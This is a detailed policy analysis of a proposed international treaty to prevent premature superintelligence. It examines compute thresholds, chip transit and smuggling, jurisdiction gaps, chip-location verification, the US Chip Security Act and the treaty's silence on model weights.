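*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that training efficiency improves about sixfold a year, twice the figure in the MIRI draft. At that rate, a run at MIRI's threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP will achieve in two years what takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP now, and in a little over two and a half years what takes 10²⁶ FLOP now. Anthropic used less than 10²⁶ FLOP for most of its 2026 models, so a developer could then match those models without exceeding the threshold.

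Much of the safety margin may already be gone. Scher and colleagues set the 10²⁴ FLOP threshold slightly below the training compute of the leading models in August 2025, as a buffer against better algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year, it has risen about elevenfold in the sixteen months since. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP can now achieve what took about 10²⁵ then, well above what DeepSeek-R1 used. MIRI expected the agreement to take effect one to two years after publication and noted that recent data pointed to growth faster than threefold a year.

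Progress may also be speeding up. The nonprofit METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That finding covers more than training efficiency, but Kaplan also writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years.

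But a secret project would benefit only from methods it knew about. Anthropic redacted much of METR's report, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that revealing what drives the speed-up might give others a roadmap. So the limit may weaken more slowly for a group working outside the leading companies than for a state that can recruit their staff or steal their research.

One of the drafters' two replies is that the limits can change. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body can lower a threshold immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it, and either the United States or China can veto it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) argues that any compute threshold needs a mechanism for updating it. With this mechanism, the old threshold returns when the two countries disagree,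 and it gets weaker every month. It would be safer to lower the limit on a fixed schedule unless both agreed to stop.

The other reply is to ban research that weakens the limit. The MIRI draft restricts work on more efficient training, on distributed training that could escape monitoring, and on faster chips. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because few people have the skills. They estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But they admit that a handful of researchers with ordinary hardware might go unnoticed. Their main checks are interviews and employment records, which also depend on people doing the research. MIRI warned that research bans would be harder to verify if AI able to do such research became widespread, and AI already does a growing share of it at the leading laboratories.

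Limits on hardware help the research ban somewhat. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and if researchers need large experiments to find better algorithms, a shortage of chips would slow them down. Even so, MIRI describes its FLOP figures as a gamble that nobody can build superintelligence with 10²⁴ FLOP and the methods known when the agreement starts, or with 10²² FLOP and whatever people discover illegally afterwards.

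### The case that sixteen chips is too few

Some readers of the draft think its cluster limit is far too strict. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the largest known when MIRI published, would take sixteen H100s roughly a thousand years. No model trained on that much compute has caused a catastrophe, so a limit of 64 chips might seem safe enough. The strict limit would also require a university department with three eight-chip servers to move them to a declared data centre, although the department could still use them remotely.

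The answer depends on how fast algorithms improve. If efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, in four years the same result would take about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, which sixteen H100s could do in nine months and 64 could do in ten weeks. If the research ban worked, the run would still take close to a thousand years and the critics would be right. So anyone who trusts the research ban can accept a looser cluster limit, and anyone who doesn't should probably want an even tighter one. Scher and colleagues mention eight H100-equivalents as a possible later limit.

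Tightening the threshold would be politically difficult. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* argues that as computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more of the industry, which creates pressure to raise it to spare small companies. MIRI also says that clusters of sixteen chips probably can't be monitored reliably even now.

### Consumer chips, inference and exemptions

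The MIRI draft can cover consumer graphics cards. Its definition of AI chips includes hardware that people can effectively repurpose for AI, and whether a cluster is covered depends on the chips' combined speed. By MIRI's comparison with the H100, somewhere between 50 and 160 home computers in one building would be enough.

Finding such a cluster is harder than defining it. Scher and colleagues ask states only for a "reasonable effort" to monitor chip sales above one H100-equivalent, so someone who bought gaming cards a few at a time could stay out of the records. A public network of volunteers' computers could also become very large. Folding@home, which used such a network to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Epoch AI calculates that a network of that speed could complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twenty times MIRI's limit, in 100 days. Nobody could recruit that many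 volunteers in secret, but a state that isn't a Party could let the network operate openly.

Inference is hard to separate from training when developers use reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. Making the attempts is inference, and it can take most of the compute. Epoch AI reports that in a run called INTELLECT-2, the inference network used four times as much compute as the training machines.

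The MIRI draft counts reinforcement learning as training, but doesn't specify whether the compute used to generate the model's attempts at problems counts towards the FLOP total. If it doesn't, a developer could use five times the permitted compute in a run like INTELLECT-2. A developer might also generate the attempts months earlier and call them a dataset. The caps on computing speed in *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's plan avoid this problem because they apply whatever the chips are doing.

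Exemptions can also let large models through. The MIRI draft allows its technical body to approve training above 10²⁴ FLOP for safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other uses that the body's head considers safe. The United States and China can each veto an exemption. A large model trained on medical papers may also learn to reason and write code, and inspectors would find this out only by testing it after training. An exemption could limit this risk by restricting the training data as well as the declared use.

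The largest proposed exemption is for a joint international project. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) would have governments jointly build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people). The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, and the United States would have 52 per cent of the votes. Members would ban frontier training outside the project. The project could fund runs three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt.

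Forethought mainly argues that a monopoly could stop for months at a dangerous moment because it would have no close rival. Forethought also wants to prevent any single country from controlling the result. Leaders of every founding member would hold switches that could shut down the project's data centres, and the weights would be encrypted and divided among the founding members.

Critics of such exemptions reply that a compute limit exists because nobody knows how to build very powerful AI safely, and that shared ownership doesn't change this. They argue that governments will also want to cross any limit low enough for a joint laboratory to cross safely, and that a limit high enough to mark real danger should stop the joint laboratory too. Scholefield and colleagues take a similar view and exempt nobody. Scher and colleagues mention a globally monitored project only as one possible condition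 for ending the halt.

The exemption is also a control gap for a state outside the project. China could join Forethought's project but not as a founder, so it would have no shutdown switch. It would be asked to give up its own frontier training while others trained larger models than before, and it would need some right of inspection to verify what they were building.

### Places where jurisdiction is unclear

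The MIRI draft makes each Party responsible for covered clusters "within their jurisdiction", but its list of definitions doesn't include that term. This hardly matters for most data centres. For example, if an American company builds one in the United Arab Emirates and the Emirates have joined the agreement, the Emirates must declare it, whoever owns it.

If the host state has not joined, the United States would still have to prevent any entity within its jurisdiction, including the parent company, from doing forbidden training, but its duty to declare clusters would not clearly extend to chips in another country. A subsidiary registered in the host state might escape both rules. The draft makes new cases rarer by presuming that Parties will refuse to sell AI chips to non-Parties, but it does not address chips already in the host state.

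The Non-Proliferation Treaty applies inspections to nuclear material in a state's territory, under its jurisdiction, or "under its control anywhere". An AI agreement could use the same wording, and explicitly mention subsidiaries, to cover sites that a state's companies own abroad. Inspectors would still need the host country's permission, but the owner's government would at least have to declare the site or make the company leave.

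A data embassy creates the opposite problem, because two governments could each be responsible for it. It is a set of servers that one state keeps in another, under an agreement that gives the servers protections like those of an embassy. Estonia made such an agreement with Luxembourg in 2017 to store backups of government records. In April 2025 Saudi Arabia published a draft law that would allow something similar on a larger scale, with foreign law governing some data centres in the country.

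A data embassy with a covered cluster would stand on the host's territory, but the host's officials could not enter without permission. The guest state could enter, but might say that the site was outside its jurisdiction. Each state could leave it to the other to declare the site. The agreement could require both to declare it and forbid hosts from granting any immunity from the agreement's inspections.

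The law is simpler for ships. On the high seas, a ship is generally under the exclusive jurisdiction of its flag state, but owners can choose a flag from a country with which they have little connection. A flag state that is a Party must declare any covered cluster on board, but if the flag state is not a Party, no one has to declare it. Power would not be an obstacle, because ten thousand H100s need about ten megawatts and the engines of a large container ship can produce several times that.

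The MIRI draft requires declared facilities to be open to physical inspection, and suggests that inspectors should be able to reach them from an international airport within twelve hours. A ship in mid-ocean would not meet that standard. Parties could forbid covered clusters at sea, which would be a minor restriction while there is room on land.

Read literally, MIRI's draft bans covered clusters in orbit, although it does not mention space. Under Article VIII of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, the state that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction and control over it, so a Party would have to declare any covered cluster on a satellite in its registry. Because nobody can inspect the satellite, the cluster would break the access rule as soon as it was switched on. Orbital data centres are at an early stage. The American company Starcloud launched a satellite with a single H100 in November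 2025, and in January 2026 SpaceX asked the US communications regulator for permission to launch up to a million satellites for computing.

Satellites with up to sixteen H100-equivalents each would remain legal. Each would need only about sixteen kilowatts, which a large communications satellite can generate. Laser links between satellites can carry more than 25 gigabits per second, and satellites linked that fast would count as one cluster. Inspectors on the ground would have trouble checking whether the links were in use, so they would have to examine the hardware before launch. The MIRI draft requires 14 days' notice and approval for any planned transfer of AI chips, which would give inspectors a chance to do this if putting chips on a rocket counts as a transfer, but the draft doesn't specify whether it does.

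## Chips in transit between countries

A new AI chip may cross several borders before anyone switches it on. In transit, it draws no power and can't respond to a network signal, so most ways of monitoring a working chip don't apply. In the MIRI draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Article V governs the movement of AI chips from one place to another, and Article VI governs new chips from the factory until a data centre installs them. Neither article assigns any task to the countries that chips pass through.

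### One consignment under the MIRI draft

Suppose TSMC makes and packages chips in Taiwan, a contractor in Malaysia builds them into ten server racks, and the racks change aircraft in Singapore on their way to a data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Suppose also that Malaysia, Singapore and the Emirates have joined the agreement, and that Taiwan accepts inspections under a special arrangement.

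| Stage | What the draft requires | Who owes it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factory and packaging plant, Taiwan | Tracking of every chip from fabrication onwards; production stops if tracking is impossible | The treaty's technical body and Taiwan |
| Flight to Malaysia | 14 days' notice, approval before departure, a chance for inspectors to watch, agreed routing, custody and receipt | The sending and receiving sides |
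| Server assembly, Malaysia | Continued tracking; probably also declaration of the site | The technical body and Malaysia |
| Change of aircraft, Singapore | Nothing specific | Nobody clearly |
| Flight to the Emirates | The same as for the first flight, with a new notice | Malaysia and the Emirates |
| Data centre, the Emirates | Confirmation of receipt, entry in a register that the state updates at least every 90 days, monitoring of use | The Emirates |

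The notice period resembles the one in the standard safeguards agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), under which a state normally reports a large export of nuclear material at least two weeks before it is prepared for shipping. The MIRI draft is stricter because its technical body must also approve the transfer. However, approval is presumed for transfers between Parties, so the notice usually serves mainly to give inspectors time to reach the airport.

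The notice rule applies to "any planned transfer of AI chips", with no minimum size. Read literally, it would make a shop wait two weeks and obtain approval before delivering a gaming computer, since the draft can cover consumer graphics cards. The technical body would soon need to set a minimum size. Buyers could stay below any minimum by splitting their orders, so it should apply to the total a buyer receives over a year or so.

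Boxed chips probably count as a covered cluster even when unconnected, so they would have to be in a declared facility. Singapore could declare an airport warehouse, but nobody can sensibly declare an aircraft in flight. MIRI almost certainly didn't intend this, since Article VI of the draft provides for monitoring of new chips to continue "until they are installed". A separate rule for chips in transit would be better, because every transit state would have to break the current one.

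### Gaps along the route

The MIRI draft doesn't require anyone to tell a transit country, such as Singapore, that racks of AI chips are coming. Only the sending and receiving Parties must coordinate with the technical body on the route. The transit country has no explicit duty to inspect the racks, store them securely, or report it if they miss their onward shipment. The draft does give inspectors access to "transport hubs" and lets the technical body demand custody records, but both powers appear in a paragraph about consolidation, the initial gathering of existing chips into declared data centres. A government that wanted to keep inspectors out of its port could argue that the paragraph doesn't apply to later shipments.

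A stop in a non-Party's port would be riskier. The draft's presumption against transfers to non-Parties may not apply, because the draft doesn't define a transfer and a stopover isn't clearly one. The technical body could refuse to approve such a route, but the agreement should require it to refuse, since the body's inspectors would have no right to enter the port and the local government would have no duty to return the cargo.

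Free zones are areas where traders can store, repack and re-export goods without paying import duty, often with fewer customs checks. They remain part of the host country's territory, so the agreement would apply there. But the host country may know little about what is in the warehouses, and the draft doesn't require it to find out. The simplest fix would be to require any free-zone operator that accepts AI chips to keep the same records as a data centre.

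At sea, only the flag state can normally stop a ship. The MIRI draft allows Parties to intercept covered clusters, but only as a last resort against someone who is developing superintelligence or is about to. A ship that had merely left its approved route with ten racks on board probably wouldn't meet that test. Panama, Liberia and several other flag states have agreements with the United States that speed up consent to board ships suspected of carrying weapons of mass destruction. Parties could negotiate similar agreements for chips, though a flag state outside the agreement could still refuse.

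The draft's most serious omission concerns lost shipments. It sets no date by which an approved consignment must arrive and doesn't require anyone to report it missing. One GB200 rack has about as much computing capacity as 180 H100s. Running at half its peak speed with 8-bit numbers, it would reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 65 days. A thief could therefore finish a banned training run before the next 90-day update of the register. The tracking under Article VI should reveal the loss sooner, but the draft leaves the method to an unwritten annex.

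Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that chips become easier to acquire during transport as fewer are needed for a violation, but they don't think chip tracking stops working at any particular number. That is reasonable if tracking only has to show that a chip is missing. If inspectors also have to recover the chips in time, the number missing matters a lot. At the same speed, 1,000 missing H100s could reach MIRI's limit in twelve days.

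Customs officers may also seize the racks, for instance because of false paperwork. Many customs services auction what they seize, but the draft requires a Party to get approval before selling the racks and to have any destruction supervised. It doesn't specify whom the Party should notify or where to keep the racks during a court case that might last years.

Parties may move chips in an emergency, such as a flood at a data centre, and report it afterwards, "as soon as practicable". The technical body then checks that the transfer happened as reported. This exception is reasonable, but the draft doesn't define an emergency, limit the number of chips or set a reporting deadline, and inspectors who arrive later can count only the chips that are still there. A 24-hour deadline would help, as would a rule that chips moved in an emergency must go to a site the state has already declared.

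### Transit in the other drafts

The Pause Button, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, comes closest to giving transit countries a role. It proposes that national customs agencies inspect chip shipments, check them against a registry, and seize undeclared or blacklisted hardware. Its section on custody doesn't distinguish imports from goods in transit, so a customs agency could be unsure whether it may hold a shipment addressed to a buyer in another country.

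Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals in a table and mark only two, the MIRI draft and one study of verification methods, as including a policy to detect illegal chip trade. They mark neither *A Narrow Path* nor Aguirre's plan as including that policy or export controls on AI chips. They mark every proposal except The Pause Button as including a registry of chip locations, although The Pause Button describes a registry that records each chip's owner, transfers and place of use.

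### What older treaties ask of transit states

The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, which covers conventional weapons, is more explicit about transit than any of the AI drafts. It defines "transfer" to include transit and transshipment, so its absolute prohibitions, such as the one on arms for genocide, apply even to countries that arms only pass through. Article 9 also requires each Party to regulate transit through its jurisdiction "where necessary and feasible", which leaves governments a great deal of discretion. The treaty requires a risk assessment only from the exporter, and only encourages transit states to keep records.

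Since 2004, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 has required every UN member to maintain "appropriate effective" controls on the export, transit, transshipment and re-export of materials related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. A committee reviews states' reports on their own laws but sends no inspectors. The resolution doesn't cover AI chips as such, but it led many governments to pass transit laws, such as Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act of 2010, that they can now apply to other goods.

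Article 7 of the EU's 2021 dual-use regulation lets a member state prohibit the transit of listed goods with both civilian and military uses. The rule covers goods transshipped in a free zone and goods that stay on the same ship or aircraft. But the state must have grounds to think that the goods are or may be intended for weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. A shipment for an undeclared commercial data centre might therefore pass legally. Even when the state has such grounds, it is not required to stop the shipment.

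Nuclear-weapon-free zones leave still more of the decision about transit to each member. States in a zone agree not to make, acquire or station nuclear weapons on their territory, but the South Pacific treaty of 1985 lets each of them decide whether to admit foreign ships and aircraft that may be carrying such weapons. The later treaties for South-East Asia, Africa and Central Asia contain similar clauses. The Latin American treaty of 1967 doesn't mention transit, and its drafters left the decision to the state concerned.

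States kept this freedom partly to protect their alliances. Australia wanted American warships to continue visiting its ports. New Zealand refused ships that might be carrying nuclear weapons, and in 1986 the United States suspended its security obligations to New Zealand. A ban would also have been hard to verify, because Washington would neither confirm nor deny that a particular ship carried nuclear weapons, and port officials have no right to search a foreign warship. The nuclear powers also insisted on free navigation, and the zones needed them to sign protocols promising not to use nuclear weapons against members.

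Most of these reasons are weak for chips. Commercial carriers have no immunity from search in port, and they already file cargo lists. No country's defence depends on secretly shipping commercial servers through another country's airport. The reasons would still apply to chips on military aircraft, so an agreement should require governments to send chips by commercial carrier or let inspectors seal the crates.

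Trade is a better reason for transit states to be cautious. World trade law guarantees freedom of transit, with an exception for essential security interests, and ports compete on speed. Singapore handles more than 40 million standard containers a year and can't open them all. But an approved consignment comes with 14 days' notice, so officers would know which crate to check. Smuggled chips come without notice, so to find them a transit state needs good intelligence, some random checks and the power to hold suspicious cargo. Even then, Singapore can't search ships that pass through the strait without calling at its port, because they have a right of passage.

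Other treaties offer better models for an AI agreement. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste requires the exporting state to wait for consent from transit states that are Parties, unless they have waived it. Transit states have 60 days to reply, which would be far too slow for chips that lose value every month, but a shorter period could work. Under the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, a Party may not let nuclear material pass through its territory from one non-Party to another without assurances, as far as practicable, that the material will be protected on the way.

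The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement takes a third approach, which is probably the best fit. The exporting state is responsible for nuclear material until the importing state takes over, at the latest when the material arrives. Other states aren't responsible just because the material crosses their territory or travels under their flag. The exporting and importing states must agree on the point of handover, and a significant delay that suggests a loss requires a special report. A similar clause in an AI agreement would always make one government responsible for the ten racks, even if Singapore refused to help.

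### How many chips go astray

Smugglers already divert AI chips, sending them to places or users that the authorities haven't approved. This shows how hard it is to control chips in transit, although the smugglers are evading American export rules and not a treaty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls depend on someone detecting diversion through third countries, but don't provide the means to do it.

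Scher and colleagues write that 100,000 to 1 million H100s have probably been smuggled into China. They give no method, and the tenfold range suggests that the true number is largely unknown. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, in a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, used public evidence to estimate how many chips were smuggled in 2024 alone. Their range was even wider, from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000.

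Nvidia chips worth an estimated $1 billion reportedly reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025, according to *5G CATS* (2026). At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, that would be some 32,000 chips, or roughly 130,000 a year, which is close to Grunewald and Fist's median. This match is weak evidence, because black-market prices are higher and newer chips cost more, so the real number of chips could be well below this estimate.

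One could also subtract the chips with known owners from total production. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work would leave about a million unaccounted for. This remainder is a rough measure of how many chips could be hidden. It is not an estimate of smuggling, because it includes chips whose owners are legitimate but obscure and misses chips that a known company bought and later passed on.

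Even the low end of MIRI's range, 100,000 H100s, would matter to a treaty. In a single cluster, those chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours and 10²⁷ FLOP, the highest threshold for a ban in any of the drafts, in about four months. Such a cluster is unlikely today because smuggled chips are probably spread among many owners, but a government that wanted to build one could start by buying up smuggled chips.

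### Prosecutions and new rules in transit countries

In August 2025, federal prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two Chinese nationals living in California with shipping restricted Nvidia chips to China through freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. The alleged exports lasted almost three years. On 1 October 2026, police arrested the owner of a Californian server business on an indictment that alleges a larger scheme along the same route, involving more than $300 million worth of servers and false documents about the buyers. *5G CATS* notes that investigators built these cases from shipping and payment records, months or years after the chips had gone. In that time, a buyer could have completed many training runs that MIRI's limits would forbid.

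Another American indictment in 2026 charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, including an executive. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes prosecutors' allegation that the group showed inspectors dummy servers in place of real ones already sent to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. If the allegations are true, inspectors who relied on counting boxes and reading labels would have confirmed a false declaration.

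In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud, accusing them of deceiving suppliers about who would use servers that went on to Malaysia. It did not charge them with breaching chip controls because it doesn't enforce other countries' unilateral export rules. An international agreement would change this for any transit state that joined, because the rules would then be its own.

Singapore also shows why sales records are a poor guide for inspectors trying to locate chips. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia attributed about 18 per cent of its revenue to customers billed in Singapore but shipped less than 2 per cent there. Most of the difference is ordinary business, since multinational companies often handle invoices in one place.

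Malaysia has gone further than most transit states. Since July 2025, it has required a permit to export, transship or transit high-performance American AI chips. A trader who suspects that an unlisted item will be misused must notify the authorities at least 30 days before moving it, which is longer than MIRI's notice period. This shows that a busy trading country is willing to regulate transit, but it isn't evidence that the rule works, because a permit system mostly reveals the shipments that people apply for.

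In the Gulf, the United States has relied on conditions attached to sales. In November 2025 it authorised the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. These conditions cover chips sold to named buyers, but do little to control cargo that passes through a Gulf free zone on the way to someone else. A 2021 Emirati law controls the transit and transshipment of goods with weapons uses, and the Emirates could extend it to AI chips.

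### Registries and custody records

A registry lists every chip by serial number, with its owner and location. A chain of custody also records each handover, so investigators can see who last had a missing chip. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes to hold that last holder responsible. This would give each company a reason to check the next one before handing over the chips. Random audits would probably be enough to find evidence of large-scale diversion, because a frontier training run needs so many chips. That argument is much weaker for the MIRI draft, because seventeen missing H100s are enough to form a cluster it covers.

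*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes using export licences to record chip transfers. A seller would list the chips, their recipient and any planned transfers, and cameras in the data centre could confirm that the chips stayed there. Governments could start quickly, since they already run licensing offices. But a licence describes what people intend to do with the chips, so someone still has to check it against what arrives.

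Nvidia sells through server builders and a few large distributors, who pass chips on to a network of small resellers around the world. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that following the paper trail for every chip through that network isn't feasible, and suggest checking random samples. Even for a sample, American officials often can't see a foreign company's records without help from its government. People can also forge documents, so Avellar and Grunewald expect such checks to work only against smugglers of low to moderate sophistication.

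A treaty would partly solve this problem by requiring Parties to open those records. Existing chips would remain a weak point, because only new chips would carry the cryptographic identifier that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose, and MIRI's register includes serial numbers only "where available".

Registries also allow surprise checks. Avellar and Grunewald describe random return requests, in which officials pick serial numbers and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby embassy or similar office. The short deadline makes it hard to bring a chip back from another country in time. The burden on owners would be small, since data centres already replace faulty chips. In one study of 1,056 Nvidia chips, about 0.45 per cent needed replacing each year.

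The number of requests depends on how small a loss the inspectors want to find:

chance of finding a missing chip = 1 − (1 − share missing)^(number of requests)

If a tenth of the chips are missing, thirty random requests have a 96 per cent chance of revealing it. But if one rack of 72 chips is missing from a data centre with 20,000, thirty requests have only a 10 per cent chance, and inspectors would need about 640 for a 90 per cent chance. Random returns are therefore better for detecting large-scale smuggling than for detecting the loss of one rack. Checking every consignment on arrival is a more efficient way to detect a missing rack.

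Serial numbers alone aren't enough to identify the chips, because people can move labels from one device to another. Modern AI chips also contain a secret cryptographic key, which a chip can use to prove its identity once someone powers it up. Inspectors could seal the crates at the factory, then switch on the racks at the data centre and compare each chip's response with the registry, which would expose any dummy servers. With checks at both ends and a firm arrival date, nobody would need to watch the chips constantly in transit. A government would know within days if chips were missing, though it would still have to find them.

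### Verifying a chip's location remotely

The same secret key allows a remote check. A reference server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs an answer, and the server measures how long this takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a message to a chip and gets a reply within ten milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away and can't be in mainland China. Real networks are slower, so a chip in Malaysia might also take longer than ten milliseconds to reply. The servers therefore have to be close to the data centres.

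Checking chips' locations with firmware and a network of servers would be cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Researchers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own, reportedly starting with its Blackwell chips. The method also reveals less than an inspection, because it can show which region a chip is in without identifying the building or the work done there.

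Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that the check can't detect diversion during shipping, because it begins only when someone installs the chip and connects it. A diverted chip would never respond to the check, but a missing response is useful only if the registry gives a deadline for responding and someone investigates if the chip misses it.

Location checks can also fail after installation. An owner can delay a chip's responses to make its location uncertain, and a system that infers distance from typical network speeds may misjudge the location of a chip on an unusually fast link. Whoever controls a reference server can falsify its measurements. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, regard protecting the chip's key as the main security problem. Another device with a copy of the key could respond from the approved location while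 the real chip operated elsewhere. They recommend physical inspections because governments could use them immediately, and expect remote checks to need better chip security first.

Between rivals, who runs the system matters as much as the technology. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chips, after American lawmakers had called for chip tracking. Beijing is unlikely to accept evidence from reference servers run by Nvidia or the US government. The technical body would have to run the servers, or each side would need its own, and Chinese chips would need equivalent keys.

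### The Chip Security Act

The United States is close to requiring some form of location check by law. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. By November the Senate had added it to its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to include it in the final package, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass that package, but it has passed an annual defence bill every year for half a century.

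The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The department could choose signals that reveal the chip's location, but it could also accept measures outside the chip, namely inspections or statements from companies. If it chose company statements, the law would add little to existing paperwork, which smugglers already falsify.

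Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the Act's text calls for "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice. An owner who knows the date can put the right equipment in place beforehand. The objection is sound, and the Super Micro case suggests the risk is real. The Commerce Department could fix this in its regulations without a new law. Rehman also thinks the Act's deadlines are too long given how quickly AI is developing.

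The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's own work on location software makes his account plausible, at least for tracking that stops ordinary smugglers.

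An international agreement would need more than the Act provides. The Act concerns American-controlled chips abroad, so China would learn nothing from it about chips inside the United States, and it gives other governments no access to the results. It seems to cover chips already abroad only when someone moves them again. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the export control office in the Commerce Department, would enforce it, and Avellar and Grunewald describe the Bureau as underfunded and reliant on outdated technology. Still, a year or two of mandatory checks would produce a record of how often location checks fail and how often a failure turns out to be a smuggled chip, which no treaty draft has.

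## Model weights and remote access

Officials can count chips and hold them at a border, but the weights of a trained model are files that anyone with access can copy perfectly and send abroad in minutes, leaving the original in place. Most of the drafts deal with this only indirectly, by limiting the chips that a model needs to run. A state can also benefit from a foreign model without receiving its weights, by training another model on its answers or by renting chips in another country.

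### Copying a trillion weights

A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up one terabyte. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in 2025, is about this size. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, which is ordinary for a data centre, the transfer takes:

10¹² bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

Developers can store each weight with more or less precision, which changes the size of the file and the number of chips needed to hold it in memory.

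| Precision | File size | Time at 10 gigabits a second | Time at 1 gigabit a second | H100s needed to hold the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2 terabytes | 27 minutes | 4.4 hours | 25 |
| 8-bit | 1 terabyte | 13 minutes | 2.2 hours | 13 |
| 4-bit | 0.5 terabytes | 7 minutes | 1.1 hours | 7 |

The last column matters because the MIRI draft treaty lets people keep up to sixteen H100s without declaring them. Thirteen can hold the one-terabyte model, and the other three provide some working memory. Someone with a stolen copy could therefore run it on undeclared chips, but only for a limited number of users, which might be enough for planning a cyberattack, for example.

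Copying also defeats the usual way of checking on dangerous material. Nuclear inspectors compare what entered a plant with what left and what remains, and a shortfall suggests that someone has diverted the rest. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so inspectors would find no shortfall. For the same reason, a state that promises to delete a model can show inspectors an empty disk but can't prove that it has no other copy.

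Inspectors could register each model by its hash, a short code calculated from the model's file. Any change to the file changes the hash. Inspectors could then confirm that a declared data centre was running a registered model. The register would not help them find copies elsewhere, and a thief could avoid a match by changing a single weight.

### What the drafts say about weights

None of the fifteen articles in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* limits who may hold, copy, publish or send model weights.

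| Act | What the MIRI draft requires |
|---|---|
| Running a model made before the agreement | Allowed, but large clusters must be in monitored data centres |
| Training that model further | No run above 10²³ FLOP |
| Keeping or copying its weights | Nothing |
| Publishing its weights or sending them abroad | Nothing specific to weights |
| Giving inspectors access to a new model | For runs above 10²² FLOP, saved versions on request, including the finished model |
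| Deleting the weights from an illegal run | Nothing |

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would let people keep running published models because nobody can recall the files. That reason doesn't apply to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. When an agreement takes effect, a handful of companies will hold the only authorised copies of the most capable models. The draft would let those companies publish the weights or sell them to a customer in a non-Party state. It includes a presumption that Parties will refuse to sell chips to that customer, but no similar presumption for weights.

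The omission also weakens the draft's protection for whistleblowers, which covers people who report violations or other activities that pose a serious risk of human extinction. Since sending weights abroad does not violate the draft, an employee who reported it would have to argue that it posed a serious risk of extinction.

A Party that discovers an illegal training run must report it and halt it if it is still going, but the draft doesn't mention the weights the run has already produced. The Executive Council can demand more monitoring, make the state give up hardware or call for sanctions. It could presumably also argue that running the model amounts to deploying something the agreement presumes to be an attempt at superintelligence. An explicit duty to stop using the weights and delete every copy would be clearer, even though inspectors could never fully confirm the deletion.

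Two of the draft's articles conflict over the model copies that inspectors receive. Under Article X, the treaty's technical body passes all the information it receives to the United States and China. Under Article XIII, Parties don't get access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. If saved weights count as information, Article X would give both governments any new model that the technical body had asked to see. Article XIII should prevail, and having inspectors test models only on the developer's premises would be safer still.

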